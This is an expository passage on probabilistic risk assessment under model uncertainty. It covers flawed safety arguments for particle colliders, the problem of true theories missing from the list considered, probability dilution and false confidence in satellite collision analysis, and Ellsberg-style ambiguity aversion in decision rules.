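A risk assessment can also go wrong as a whole. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they are really giving its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The law of total probability then gives

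P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument fails, and the risk would be 1 in 10,000 in that case, then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁷.

The total is about a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report's argument is flawed. The correction would hardly matter for a common risk. If the report had estimated the risk at 10%, the same doubt about its argument would have changed the answer by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

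Allowing for a possible mistake is likely to raise a very low estimate, because an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion but can rise by much more. For risks in general, Ord and colleagues accept that a mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too high as too low. Extra uncertainty can sometimes lower an estimate, as it does for some satellite collisions when the tracking data get worse.

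A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Studies of hospital drug charts imply that 1% to 2% of doses are wrong, even though lives depend on them. Models also fail, as in 1954, when the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old at a time when nobody knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.

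Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might produce "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

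The safety case turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be around to notice if they had, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By then RHIC had been running for five years. Another team had published an upper limit of 1 in 5,000 on the probability of catastrophe, under one set of assumptions, and called the margin comfortable. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the team changed the limit to 1 in 50,000 after the physicist Adrian Kent found problems in its analysis. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent argues that such limits are not small when the whole planet is at stake.

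The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN was black holes. The layered safety analysis argued that any black holes would quickly decay, that those which did not would probably keep an electric charge, and that if they did neither, dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because a flaw in one layer does not invalidate the others, but they do not think it is enough. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs, P(X | not A) × P(not A), has to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 is seriously flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%.

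Ord and colleagues concede that we have "very little idea" of the risk given a flaw, P(X | not A), yet their conclusion depends on it almost entirely. In their version of the one-in-a-billion example, they set it at 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, which makes the total ten times higher, at about one in a million. If P(X | not A) were one in a trillion, the possibility of a flaw would add practically nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests that the LHC assessment might have a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of being in error, but adds that an error would not mean that the collider is dangerous. For example, after Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw in the RHIC assessment, their limit on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original limit.

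Scott Alexander's 2010 essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* proposes that the missing number, the probability of an event if the argument about it fails, should be the probability we would have given it without the argument. If an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, a bug in the model should move us back towards 50%. But a mistake about how a billion-player lottery works gives no reason to think that any particular player is more likely to win. For a collider, people disagree about what the starting probability is. Someone who thinks that new physics experiments could plausibly be dangerous will pick a much higher number than someone who regards the end of the world as one of countless far-fetched outcomes.

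Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, makes a related complaint about arguments for giving priority to the far future. He thinks that strong claims without evidence deserve very low probabilities by default, and that people should argue for a figure like 1% instead of just assigning it. Richard Yetter-Chappell, a philosopher he criticises, replies that he was explaining how expected value works and that his 1% was only an illustration. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the demand for evidence more practically. It argues that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and that people who manage risks often have to work with rough, contested expert judgements.

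The formula is probably most useful for working out how small P(X | not A) would have to be for the action to be acceptable, and then asking whether anyone has a good argument that it is that small, as Ord and colleagues did for the LHC. Used this way, the formula does not rule out every action. For example, they say that there is no plausible way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy it.

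Independent checks can reduce the chance of a flaw. Two independent arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of both failing, but two that rest on the same theory could fail together. An argument is more fragile if it needs all its steps to hold. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found that confidence in an AI safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, can fall towards zero if the case depends on many independent claims. With 30 such claims, each 95% certain, the chance that all are true is 21%.

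### When the true theory is not on the list

A theory that nobody thought of has a weight of zero. Bayes' rule can only multiply that weight, so no amount of evidence can raise it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats doubt about whether the list of theories and its categories are adequate as a third kind of uncertainty, called ontological, in addition to aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Guarantees based on the worst plausible theory usually also assume that the true theory is on the list.

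When none of the theories under consideration is true, the posterior tends to settle on whichever comes closest to predicting the bulk of the data. That theory may be badly wrong about rare harm. Suppose a machine's warning light is lit on half of all days, and the machine injures someone on one day in 10,000, regardless of the light. An engineer is considering two theories. Theory A is right about the light but puts the daily chance of an injury at one in a million. Theory B is right about the injuries but predicts that the light will be lit on 60% of days.

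Suppose the engineer starts with equal weights, and the next 1,000 days bring 500 warning lights and no injuries. Theory A is now ahead by about 800 million to one, and the averaged harm probability is about one in a million per day, a hundredth of the true figure. An injury is 100 times as likely under theory B, but seeing one would still leave theory A ahead by about 8 million to one. The engineer's estimate of the injury risk therefore depends almost entirely on data about the light.

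Statisticians call a problem M-closed if the true model is on the list. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) distinguishes this from M-complete problems, where someone can conceive of the true model but cannot write it down or use it, and M-open problems, where nobody can specify it at all. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, call model averaging flawed in the M-open case and recommend a method called stacking. It ignores the posterior probabilities of the models and chooses the weights that would have made the combined prediction most accurate on data left out of the fitting. With a logarithmic score, the weights maximise

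Σ (over observations) log [ Σ (over models) weight × P(observation | the other data, model) ],

where the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends the method for cases where a language model writes the candidate models, since there is no reason to expect one of them to be true.

Stacking is designed for accurate prediction, and a score over ordinary days provides very little information about rare injuries. In the machine example, stacking would give theory A all the weight after 1,000 days without an injury. After 10,000 days with one injury and the light on half the time, it would give theory B about 4% of the weight. That raises the estimated risk to about 5 in a million, which is closer than model averaging's estimate of one in a million but still only a twentieth of the true risk.

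Another remedy is to add more theories to the list. The engineer mistakenly tied the frequency of the light to the frequency of injuries, and a broader prior would let the two vary separately. Draper recommends expanding a model in directions that the context suggests, but he also explains why nobody can include everything. Assigning a probability to every possible pattern of ten yes-or-no observations takes 1,023 separate numbers, far more than ten observations could determine.

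Even with a broad prior, the estimate also depends heavily on judgement when the harm is rare. Suppose the engineer treats the daily injury rate as an unknown θ. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, 1,000 days without an injury give an estimate of about 1 in 1,000. A prior that strongly favours low rates, with a density proportional to θ⁻⁰·⁹⁹, gives about 1 in 100,000 from the same data. The true rate lies between them, and it would take many more days to show that either estimate is wrong.

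The engineer could instead reserve some weight for a catch-all theory, "something else". If it has a weight of 1% and a harm probability of 1 in 100, it adds 1 in 10,000 to the average. But these numbers are no easier to find than P(X | not A) was for the collider. They are also hard to update, because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each theory, and "something else" does not predict anything in particular. Draper asks how much probability an oil forecaster should have given to an event like the 1973 oil embargo several years beforehand, and concludes that the problem has no solution. He quotes the statistician George Barnard, who thought that when we decide, we have to act as if our list of theories were complete, while staying open to evidence that it was not.

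Such evidence may appear before a disaster does. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a risk estimate also correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. If theory A implied near misses on one day in 10,000, and the engineer counted three in the first month, the engineer would have good reason to stop relying on theory A and look for a theory that was not on the list.

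## When worse data make an action look safer

The averaged harm probability can fall as the data get worse, even though poor data usually give people more reason to worry about an action. Satellite operators face this problem when they must decide whether to move a satellite that is about to pass close to another object. Here the action is staying on course, the alternative is a manoeuvre, and H is a collision.

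### Calculating the probability of a collision

Radar and telescopes track both objects, and software uses the observations to estimate where each will be at closest approach and how large the errors are likely to be. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) describes the standard calculation. The analyst subtracts one estimated position from the other to get the offset between the objects, and combines the errors. The analyst then drops the direction of the objects' relative motion, which allows for uncertainty about timing and leaves a sideways offset in a plane. The calculation treats both objects as spheres, so they collide if the sideways offset is at most R, the sum of their radii.

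The true offset is the latent state. A collision is certain if the offset is shorter than R and impossible if it is longer, so averaging over the offset amounts to finding how much of the posterior lies inside a circle of radius R:

P(collision | data) = ∫ (over offsets shorter than R) p(offset | data)

The posterior is usually a bell curve centred on the estimated offset. Bayes' rule gives this shape if the tracking errors are normally distributed and the prior is flat, meaning it treats every offset as equally plausible, however large. Researchers supporting the Space Shuttle had developed the method by 1992. Operators typically move a satellite when the probability reaches 1 in 10,000, according to *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019).

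### Probability dilution

Suppose the errors have the same standard deviation, S, in both directions of the plane, and the best estimate is a direct hit. The posterior density at a distance r from the centre is then exp(−r²/2S²) / 2πS². A thin ring at that distance has a circumference of 2πr, so adding up the rings from the centre out to R gives

P(collision) = ∫₀ᴿ (r/S²) exp(−r²/2S²) dr = 1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

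When tracking estimates a direct hit, the probability of a collision is 86% if S is half of R, 39% if S equals R, and only 0.5% if S is ten times R. No other estimate gives a higher probability, so with errors ten times the combined size of the objects, the analyst will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellite is safe, whether or not it is going to be hit.

If the estimated offset has some other length D, and S is much larger than R, the density hardly varies across the circle and the probability is approximately

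(R²/2S²) × exp(−D²/2S²).

As S grows, the second factor rises towards 1, because a larger error can more easily make a real hit look like a miss. The first factor keeps shrinking, because the same total probability is spread over a larger area. The product peaks when S is about 0.7 times D and then falls, an effect engineers call probability dilution. The table gives the results for two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres.

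| Uncertainty (S) | Collision probability if the estimate is a 200 m miss | Collision probability if the estimate is a direct hit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | practically 0 | 86% |
| 50 m | 0.0007% | 2.0% |
| 100 m | 0.068% | 0.50% |
| 141 m | 0.092% | 0.25% |
| 500 m | 0.018% | 0.020% |
| 1,000 m | 0.0049% | 0.0050% |

With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), an operator who estimates that a satellite will miss by 200 metres would move it if the uncertainty were 100 or 500 metres, but not if it were a kilometre. At a kilometre, the calculated probability of collision is almost the same whether the estimate is a 200-metre miss or a direct hit. Balch and colleagues put the uncertainty at hundreds of metres in most assessments, and at kilometres for predictions made more than a week ahead.

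Dilution can happen whenever harm requires an unknown quantity to fall within a small, bounded range. A beam, by contrast, fails under any load above its strength, so if the engineer's best estimate is that it will hold, more uncertainty about the load can only raise the estimated probability of failure.

More spread in the satellite's actual path does lower the risk. Balch and colleagues imagine two satellites that are certain to collide. One is tumbling, and its operator can fire its thruster but not aim it. A random push will probably knock the satellite off its collision course, and a bigger push is more likely to do so. If the pushes shift the path with a standard deviation of S in each direction, the same formula, 1 − exp(−R²/2S²), gives the fraction of attempts that still end in a collision. Worse tracking data can produce the same spread in the calculation without changing either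 satellite's path.

### Missed collisions

Balch and colleagues also calculated how often the standard method would detect a real collision course. NASA's conjunction assessment team treated probabilities above 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ as high risk. If two satellites are heading straight for each other and the uncertainty is ten times their combined radius, the calculated probability will vary with random tracking errors but exceed that threshold 91.2% of the time. The detection rate falls to 64.8% at twenty times the radius and to zero above 33.74 times. For objects with a combined radius of five metres, the method cannot detect a collision at this threshold unless the uncertainty is below about 170 metres.

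These rates follow from the formula for dilution. When the satellites are truly on a head-on course and S is much larger than R, the factor exp(−D²/2S²) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 as the tracking errors vary. The chance of failing to detect the collision is therefore roughly the threshold divided by the highest probability the calculation can produce. At S = 10R that is 0.00044 / 0.005, or 8.8%. At S = 20R the highest probability is only 0.00125, and the chance of failing to detect the collision rises to 35%.

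A lower threshold would catch more collisions, but no single threshold gives a consistent detection rate. To miss only 1% of head-on collisions, an operator would need a threshold of about 1 in 20,000 at S = 10R and 1 in 2 million at S = 100R. Real errors also differ between directions, so each close approach would need its own threshold.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues think the problem goes beyond satellites. They say a method suffers from false confidence if there is some false proposition that it will almost always rate as almost certain. Their theorem applies to any method that expresses what the data show about an unknown quantity as a probability distribution with a density, provided the density almost never becomes infinite. For any true value θ, any level of belief below 100%, and any frequency below 100%, there is a proposition that is false when θ is the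 true value but receives at least that much belief at least that often when the data vary at random.

The proof needs only the fact that a small region cannot hold much probability. To find a false proposition that gets at least 99% belief in at least 95% of datasets:

1. The height of the posterior's peak varies from one dataset to another. Find a height η that the peak stays below in at least 95% of datasets.
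2. Draw a region around the true value with a size of 0.01/η. In those datasets, the density is nowhere above η, so the region holds a probability of at most η × 0.01/η, or 1%.
3. Consider the proposition that the true value lies outside this region. It is false, but probabilities add up to one, so it gets at least 99%.

The same proof works for other levels of belief and frequency. It also works for any amount of data. More data make the peak taller, but the region can be made smaller to compensate.

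The theorem guarantees that such a proposition exists, but not that it matters. Suppose a patient's temperature is 37.2 degrees. A nurse with an ordinary thermometer should be nearly certain that it is not within a billionth of a degree of 37.2. That belief is false but harmless, because a region that small is irrelevant to any medical decision, and nobody could have picked out the proposition without already knowing the temperature. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that it is in a sense obvious that such propositions exist, and that this is partly why statisticians have not taken the theorem very seriously.

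The proposition that two satellites will miss each other is more troubling, because operators choose it in advance and act on it. Carmichael and Williams (2018) find in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* that the more extreme cases of false confidence tend to involve marginalising several unknowns down to a single non-linear function of them. Distance is such a function, because it depends on the squares of two offsets.

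Martin proves that false confidence affects this kind of proposition. Suppose the satellites will only just touch, so the true offset lies on the edge of the collision circle, and a straight line touches the circle at that point. As the tracking errors vary, the posterior probability that the offset lies beyond the line is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, as it should be in a borderline case. But the region outside the circle includes everything beyond the line and a large area on the near side, so the posterior probability of a miss is always higher than the probability that the offset lies beyond the line. When the circle is large compared with the errors, the extra area holds little probability. But when the true distance equals S, the posterior probability of the false claim that the distance is greater than S is always at least 60%.

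### Belief that does not add up to one

The last step of the theorem's proof relies on additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a proposition and its opposite sum to one. Under this rule, an analyst with very poor data cannot assign a low probability to a collision without assigning a high one to a miss. Balch and colleagues recommend a measure of belief that allows belief in a collision and belief in a miss to both be low. They also distinguish belief, which measures the support for a proposition, from plausibility, which measures the lack of evidence against it.

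Dropping additivity is not enough, because a measure could violate it only slightly and be just as misleading. Balch and colleagues therefore also require the measure to meet the validity criterion of the statisticians Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu. For every false proposition and every α between 0 and 1, the chance that the data will give the proposition a belief of at least 1 − α must be at most α. For example, no false proposition may have more than a 1% chance of receiving at least 99% belief.

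Ordinary confidence regions meet this requirement. A 99% confidence region is a range calculated so that it contains the true value in at least 99% of repetitions. Any proposition that covers the whole region gets 99% belief, and every other proposition gets zero. A false proposition excludes the true value, so it can cover the whole region only when the region also excludes the true value, which happens at most 1% of the time. If the region includes both collisions and misses, the propositions "collision" and "miss" each get zero belief, and both remain plausible.

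For satellites, the confidence regions are ellipsoids around the two estimated positions. The operator moves the satellite whenever the gap between the ellipsoids is smaller than the objects' combined radius. An ellipsoid that extends four standard deviations has about a 99.9% chance of containing its satellite, and Balch and colleagues calculate that with ellipsoids of this size, the rule caps the risk of collision at 0.227%. This guarantee depends on the errors being normally distributed and unbiased.

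The cap limits how often the rule would fail if every approach were a collision course. Hardly any are, so the actual collision rate would be far lower. The high cap is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.01% threshold.

This approach leads to a large number of manoeuvres. Hejduk and colleagues applied several rules to about 11,000 close approaches of twelve NASA satellites in 2017 and 2018, concentrating on those subject to dilution. Two days before closest approach, the ordinary threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have required 48 manoeuvres, while a rule based on overlapping 95% regions would have required 364. Using 90% or 99% regions made little difference. Manoeuvres interrupt scientific work and carry risks, such as a thruster sticking.

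### Whether the low probability is wrong

A Bayesian can reply that most close approaches are misses, so a low probability is the right answer when the data are too poor to show otherwise. Hejduk and colleagues compare this to two cars in a large car park. Someone who doesn't know where either car is should think it unlikely that they are side by side.

Suppose the true offsets in a long series of approaches are spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres. If the objects' combined radius is 10 metres, one approach in a million is a collision. Now suppose tracking with an uncertainty of one kilometre gives an estimate of a direct hit. The probability of a collision rises fiftyfold, but only to 1 in 20,000 because it started so low. Among approaches with that estimate, 1 in 20,000 would end in a collision, so the calculated probability is correct.

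The detection rates are consistent with this. They give the probability of a warning given a collision course, but an operator needs the probability of a collision course given the data. The two can differ widely, as they did for the disease test. With one kilometre of uncertainty, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would miss every collision in the series. The four-standard-deviation ellipsoids would catch nearly all of them, but would require a manoeuvre in about a third of approaches, or more than 300,000 manoeuvres for each collision prevented. An operator who regards a collision as 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre should therefore accept the risk.

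This defence depends on the prior. If the offsets were instead spread over a circle with a radius of only 500 metres, one approach in 2,500 would be a collision. If the estimate then showed a direct hit, with one kilometre of uncertainty, the correct probability would be 0.043%. The standard formula would still give 0.005%, and an operator with a threshold of 0.01% would wrongly stay on course.

Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, criticise the flat prior for a related reason. It extends over an infinite plane, so it gives any circle around the satellite, however large, negligible weight compared with the area outside. This in effect assumes that the other object will pass infinitely far away. As the data get worse, the calculated probability of a collision falls towards zero, whereas with a realistic prior it would return to the usual rate for such approaches. They say that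 a Bayesian approach would be appropriate if reliable prior information were available for each approach. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, likewise says that anyone with genuine prior information should use it, and criticises the common practice of using a default prior instead.

One could test the prior by adding up the calculated probabilities for many approaches and comparing the total with the number of collisions. But Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the total may not match the long-run frequency of collisions, because the standard calculation relies on a questionable hidden assumption. Collisions are also so rare that the comparison would take a long time to give a conclusive result.

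### Working with the miss distance

Some statisticians prefer to infer the miss distance without a prior. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, recommend a confidence distribution, which looks like a posterior but is calculated from how often tracking would produce an estimate at least as large as the one observed. In their example, the combined radius is 2, the uncertainty is 2.5 and the estimated distance is 5. If the true distance were 2, tracking would give an estimate of at least 5 in 22% of cases, so the confidence in a collision is 22%. The flat-prior posterior gives a collision probability of slightly less than 5%.

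Cunen and colleagues also simulated satellites with a true distance of 1.99, which would barely collide, using 100,000 datasets at each noise level. The Bayesian probability of a miss rose as the noise increased. The confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only about 5% of the datasets at every noise level. They conclude that confidence distributions are free of false confidence.

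Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, object that this is true only of one-sided propositions, such as "the distance is less than 2". If the true distance is 2, a confidence distribution can give high confidence to the false proposition that the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5. But they accept that satellite operators care only about the one-sided question of whether the objects will come close enough to collide. The objection therefore hardly matters for collision warnings, though it does matter for using confidence distributions as a general replacement for probability.

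Elkantassi and Davison think dilution seems paradoxical only because people confuse an estimate with the thing it estimates. Ignoring any randomness in the satellites' motion, the true probability of a collision is either 0 or 1. The calculated probability approaches one of these values as tracking improves, so it isn't strange that a poor estimate is far from the truth. The calculated probability also tends to be too low when a collision is coming, because random errors usually make the measured offset longer than the real one. If two satellites are on course for a direct hit and the uncertainty is one kilometre in each direction, the measured offset will typically be more than a kilometre.

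They propose assuming that the satellites will pass at some unsafe distance, and considering a manoeuvre unless the data contradict this strongly enough. They applied this to the collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 in February 2009, using error sizes they chose themselves. The estimated miss distance was 698 metres. The standard collision probability was about 1 in 87,000, too low to justify a manoeuvre at the usual threshold. Their test gave values between 0.12% and 0.72%, depending on the version, which would have justified a manoeuvre at a threshold of 0.01%. The collision is weak evidence against the standard method, since events with a probability of 1 in 87,000 should sometimes happen when there are many close approaches. Dilution doesn't seem to explain the low probability either, because the error sizes they considered went up to 200 metres, and at that level more uncertainty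 would have raised the probability.

The new test also produces many more warnings. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on a NASA dataset of 76,225 real approaches, using data from about 12 hours before each one. The standard probability flagged 315 approaches at a threshold of 1 in 10,000, while the new test flagged 11,576. Raising the new test's threshold to 10% cut its warnings to 5,246, but it then did not flag 79 of the 315. The dataset contains no collisions, so the comparison cannot show which method is better at detecting them.

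### What operators do

Elkantassi and colleagues say that the ordinary collision probability was still widely used in 2025, and that operators chose their thresholds with little formal consideration of how to set them. Hejduk and Snow (2024) complain in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* that many proposed replacements don't go beyond theory.

In 2019, NASA's conjunction assessment team recommended treating diluted probabilities like any others. Hejduk and colleagues admit that a low diluted probability does not show that a satellite is safe, but they argue that operators should stay on course unless they have positive evidence of danger. They also note that operators could track only about 22,000 of the roughly 500,000 pieces of debris in Earth orbit at least a centimetre across. Since operators already accept the risk from untracked debris, Hejduk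 and colleagues think they can accept a little more from poorly tracked objects. This argument is weaker than the one about cost, because having to accept an unavoidable risk does not justify accepting one that could be avoided with little effort.

Some operators also calculate a maximum probability. They keep the estimated miss distance fixed and shrink the uncertainty until the probability peaks. For an estimated miss of 200 metres with one kilometre of uncertainty, this would raise the probability from 0.005% to 0.092%. *Pc Dilution*, documentation for the tracking service Satcat, describes reporting this maximum beside the ordinary probability when uncertainty is high. In the NASA comparison, acting on the maximum would have required 95 manoeuvres instead of 48. But the maximum is always 100% for an estimated direct hit, however poor the data are. It is also not a reliable upper limit,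 because new tracking data usually change the estimated miss distance as well as the uncertainty.

The maximum is more useful as a sign that an approach needs better tracking. Operators typically discover an approach about a week ahead and must commit to a manoeuvre about two days ahead, so they have time for more observations. In the series with one collision in a million, precise tracking after an estimated direct hit would reveal a safe miss 19,999 times out of 20,000. The operator could still prevent the one remaining collision, and would need extra observations and one manoeuvre instead of 20,000 manoeuvres.

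## Whether the average or the worst plausible theory should decide

If the limit on the risk of a serious reaction is 2%, the doctor who averages over the theories prescribes the drug, because the average risk is 1.18%. The cautious doctor refuses, because the risk is 5.5% under theory 2. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about what a decision should depend on when plausible theories conflict.

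### The case for the average

The argument for the average assumes that the doctor can give each theory an exact weight, that the loss depends only on what happens to the patient, and that the best option is the one with the lowest expected loss. Suppose again that the drug brings a benefit *b* if no harm occurs and a loss *L* if harm does occur. On a theory that puts the risk at *p*, the expected value of giving the drug is

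(1 − p) × b − p × L = b − p × (b + L).

This falls in a straight line as *p* rises, so averaging the expected value over the theories gives the same result as averaging *p* first:

expected value = b − (averaged harm probability) × (b + L).

Nothing else about the theories matters. For the next patient, this drug is as good a choice as an equally effective one that decades of use have shown to harm 1.18% of patients.

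The 2% limit implies a loss of 49 for a benefit of 1, which gives these expected values.

| | If theory 1 is true | If theory 2 is true | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | +0.65 | −1.75 | +0.41 |
| Withhold it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cautious doctor compares the worst figure in each row and withholds the drug. This protects the patient if theory 2 is true (probability 10%), but gives up an expected gain of 0.65 if theory 1 is true (probability 90%). A doctor who gives more weight to avoiding the reaction can still use the average with a larger *L*, which lowers the limit.

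The average is enough for one patient because harm either happens or does not. For 10,000 patients, a hospital needs the probability of each possible number of reactions. If it can treat 200, it could handle the average forecast of 118 reactions, but not the number expected if theory 2 is true. The average may also not be enough if people care about more than the outcome, for example if they think a reaction is worse when the doctor ignored a published warning.

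### Ellsberg's urns

The case for exact weights and expected loss rests largely on a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage listed rules that reasonable choices seem to obey, and proved that anyone who follows them acts as if they had a probability for every event and maximised expected utility. One of these rules is the sure-thing principle. If two options give the same result in some case, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is.

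Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found that many people break these rules deliberately. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. People win $100 if they draw the colour they bet on. Most do not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with known contents. No exact probabilities fit these choices, because preferring the known urn when betting on red implies that red has a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn, and preferring it when betting on black implies the same for black, but the two probabilities must add up to 1.

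Another urn tests the sure-thing principle. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red, which has a known chance of 1/3, to a bet on black. But they also prefer a bet on "black or yellow", which has a known chance of 2/3, to a bet on "red or yellow". The only difference between the two choices is that yellow now wins whichever bet they pick, so under the principle their preference between red and black should not change.

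Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg reports that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage himself, kept their choices after reconsidering them in light of the axioms. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) cites a review of 39 experiments, which found that a median of 59% of subjects were ambiguity averse. But some studies find that most people prefer the unknown odds when they stand to lose money instead of winning it. Harm is a loss, so the experiments do not clearly show that people want extra caution about it.

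Ellsberg suggests that people can have a best estimate of the probabilities and still distrust it. They might then score each option by

ρ × (expected value on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst expected value that seems reasonable),

where ρ is their confidence in the estimate, from 0 to 1. For the drug, this amounts to using a risk of ρ × 1.18% + (1 − ρ) × 5.5%. With a 2% limit, the doctor would prescribe the drug if ρ were above about 0.81.

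Ellsberg imagines a follower of Savage objecting that this counts the worst possibilities twice, because the best estimate already includes them. The person making the choice replies that the estimate is based on very little evidence and that, when the stakes are high, they would rather pick an action whose expected value does not depend much on which estimate is right. The objection is convincing if the weights reflect everything the doctor knows and the doctor trusts them, but less so if the doctor could just as easily have given theory 2 a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

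Ellsberg also admits that the rule favours familiar actions over new ones, sometimes even when the familiar ones are very risky, because people feel surer about their consequences. A doctor who used the rule might keep prescribing an old drug known to be dangerous.

### Using a set of priors

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, drop the assumption of exact weights. Someone who knows too little to settle on one prior keeps a whole set of them, C, calculates the expected utility of an action under each, and judges the action by the lowest result:

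value of an action = minimum (over priors P in C) of its expected utility under P.

They prove that people's choices fit this rule, called maximin expected utility, if and only if the choices satisfy five conditions. Most of these are standard, such as having consistent preferences between all options. One is uncertainty aversion, which means that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much. For example, a person who is indifferent between betting on red and on black in the unknown urn can toss a coin to choose the colour, which gives them exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. A doctor usually has no such hedge, because no available treatment does well exactly when the drug does badly.

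The theorem doesn't specify which priors belong in the set, and that choice can change the decision. If the doctor's set includes every possible weighting of the two theories, the worst one puts all the weight on theory 2, giving a risk of 5.5%. But if the doctor is only unsure whether theory 2 deserves a weight of 5% or 20%, the worst case is 0.8 × 0.70% + 0.2 × 5.5%, or 1.66%, and the drug meets the 2% limit. It would fail only if the set included weights on theory 2 above 27%. Being unsure of the exact weights therefore does not by itself justify acting on the worst theory.

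*Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes a stricter standard, under which one option is preferred to another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. If the doctor's set includes every weighting, neither option meets this standard, because giving the drug is better on theory 1 and withholding it is better on theory 2. The doctor then uses the maximin rule, which favours the cautious option.

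### The costs of avoiding ambiguity

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information.

The urn with three colours shows how this can happen. Suppose someone has bet on "black or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance of winning. A friend who has seen the ball offers to say whether it is yellow. If it is not, the person can switch the bet from black to red. Given that the ball is not yellow, the lowest possible chance of winning is 1/3 for red and zero for black, so a maximin chooser would switch. But a plan to switch whenever the ball is not yellow is the same as a bet on "red or yellow", which may have only a 1/3 chance of winning. A maximin chooser who foresaw this would pay the friend to keep quiet. Someone who averages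 would have no reason to, because they expect free information to leave them at least as well off.

Ambiguity aversion can also waste money. If a person bets on each colour and one draw decides both bets, exactly one bet wins whichever urn the ball comes from, so paying extra for the known urn gains nothing. *On rereading Savage* (2021) also describes a set-up in which ambiguity aversion is clearly irrational, but notes that such aversion may not violate the sure-thing principle when someone makes separate bets on independent draws.

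Experiments do not settle what people are trying to do when they choose without knowing the odds. In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) ran an experiment very close to Ellsberg's and found very similar choices, which none of the classical models of ambiguity aversion could explain. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, found that choices were as consistent with expected utility when the odds were unknown as when they were known, although subjects varied a great deal.

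In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable in the first place. This is a weakness, because an average is only as good as its weights. For a single decision with weights that the doctor can defend, the case for the average still holds despite these objections. But an average cannot assure anyone that the true risk is below a limit, and it may be low just because the data are poor, as it was for satellites.

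### A bound on the true risk

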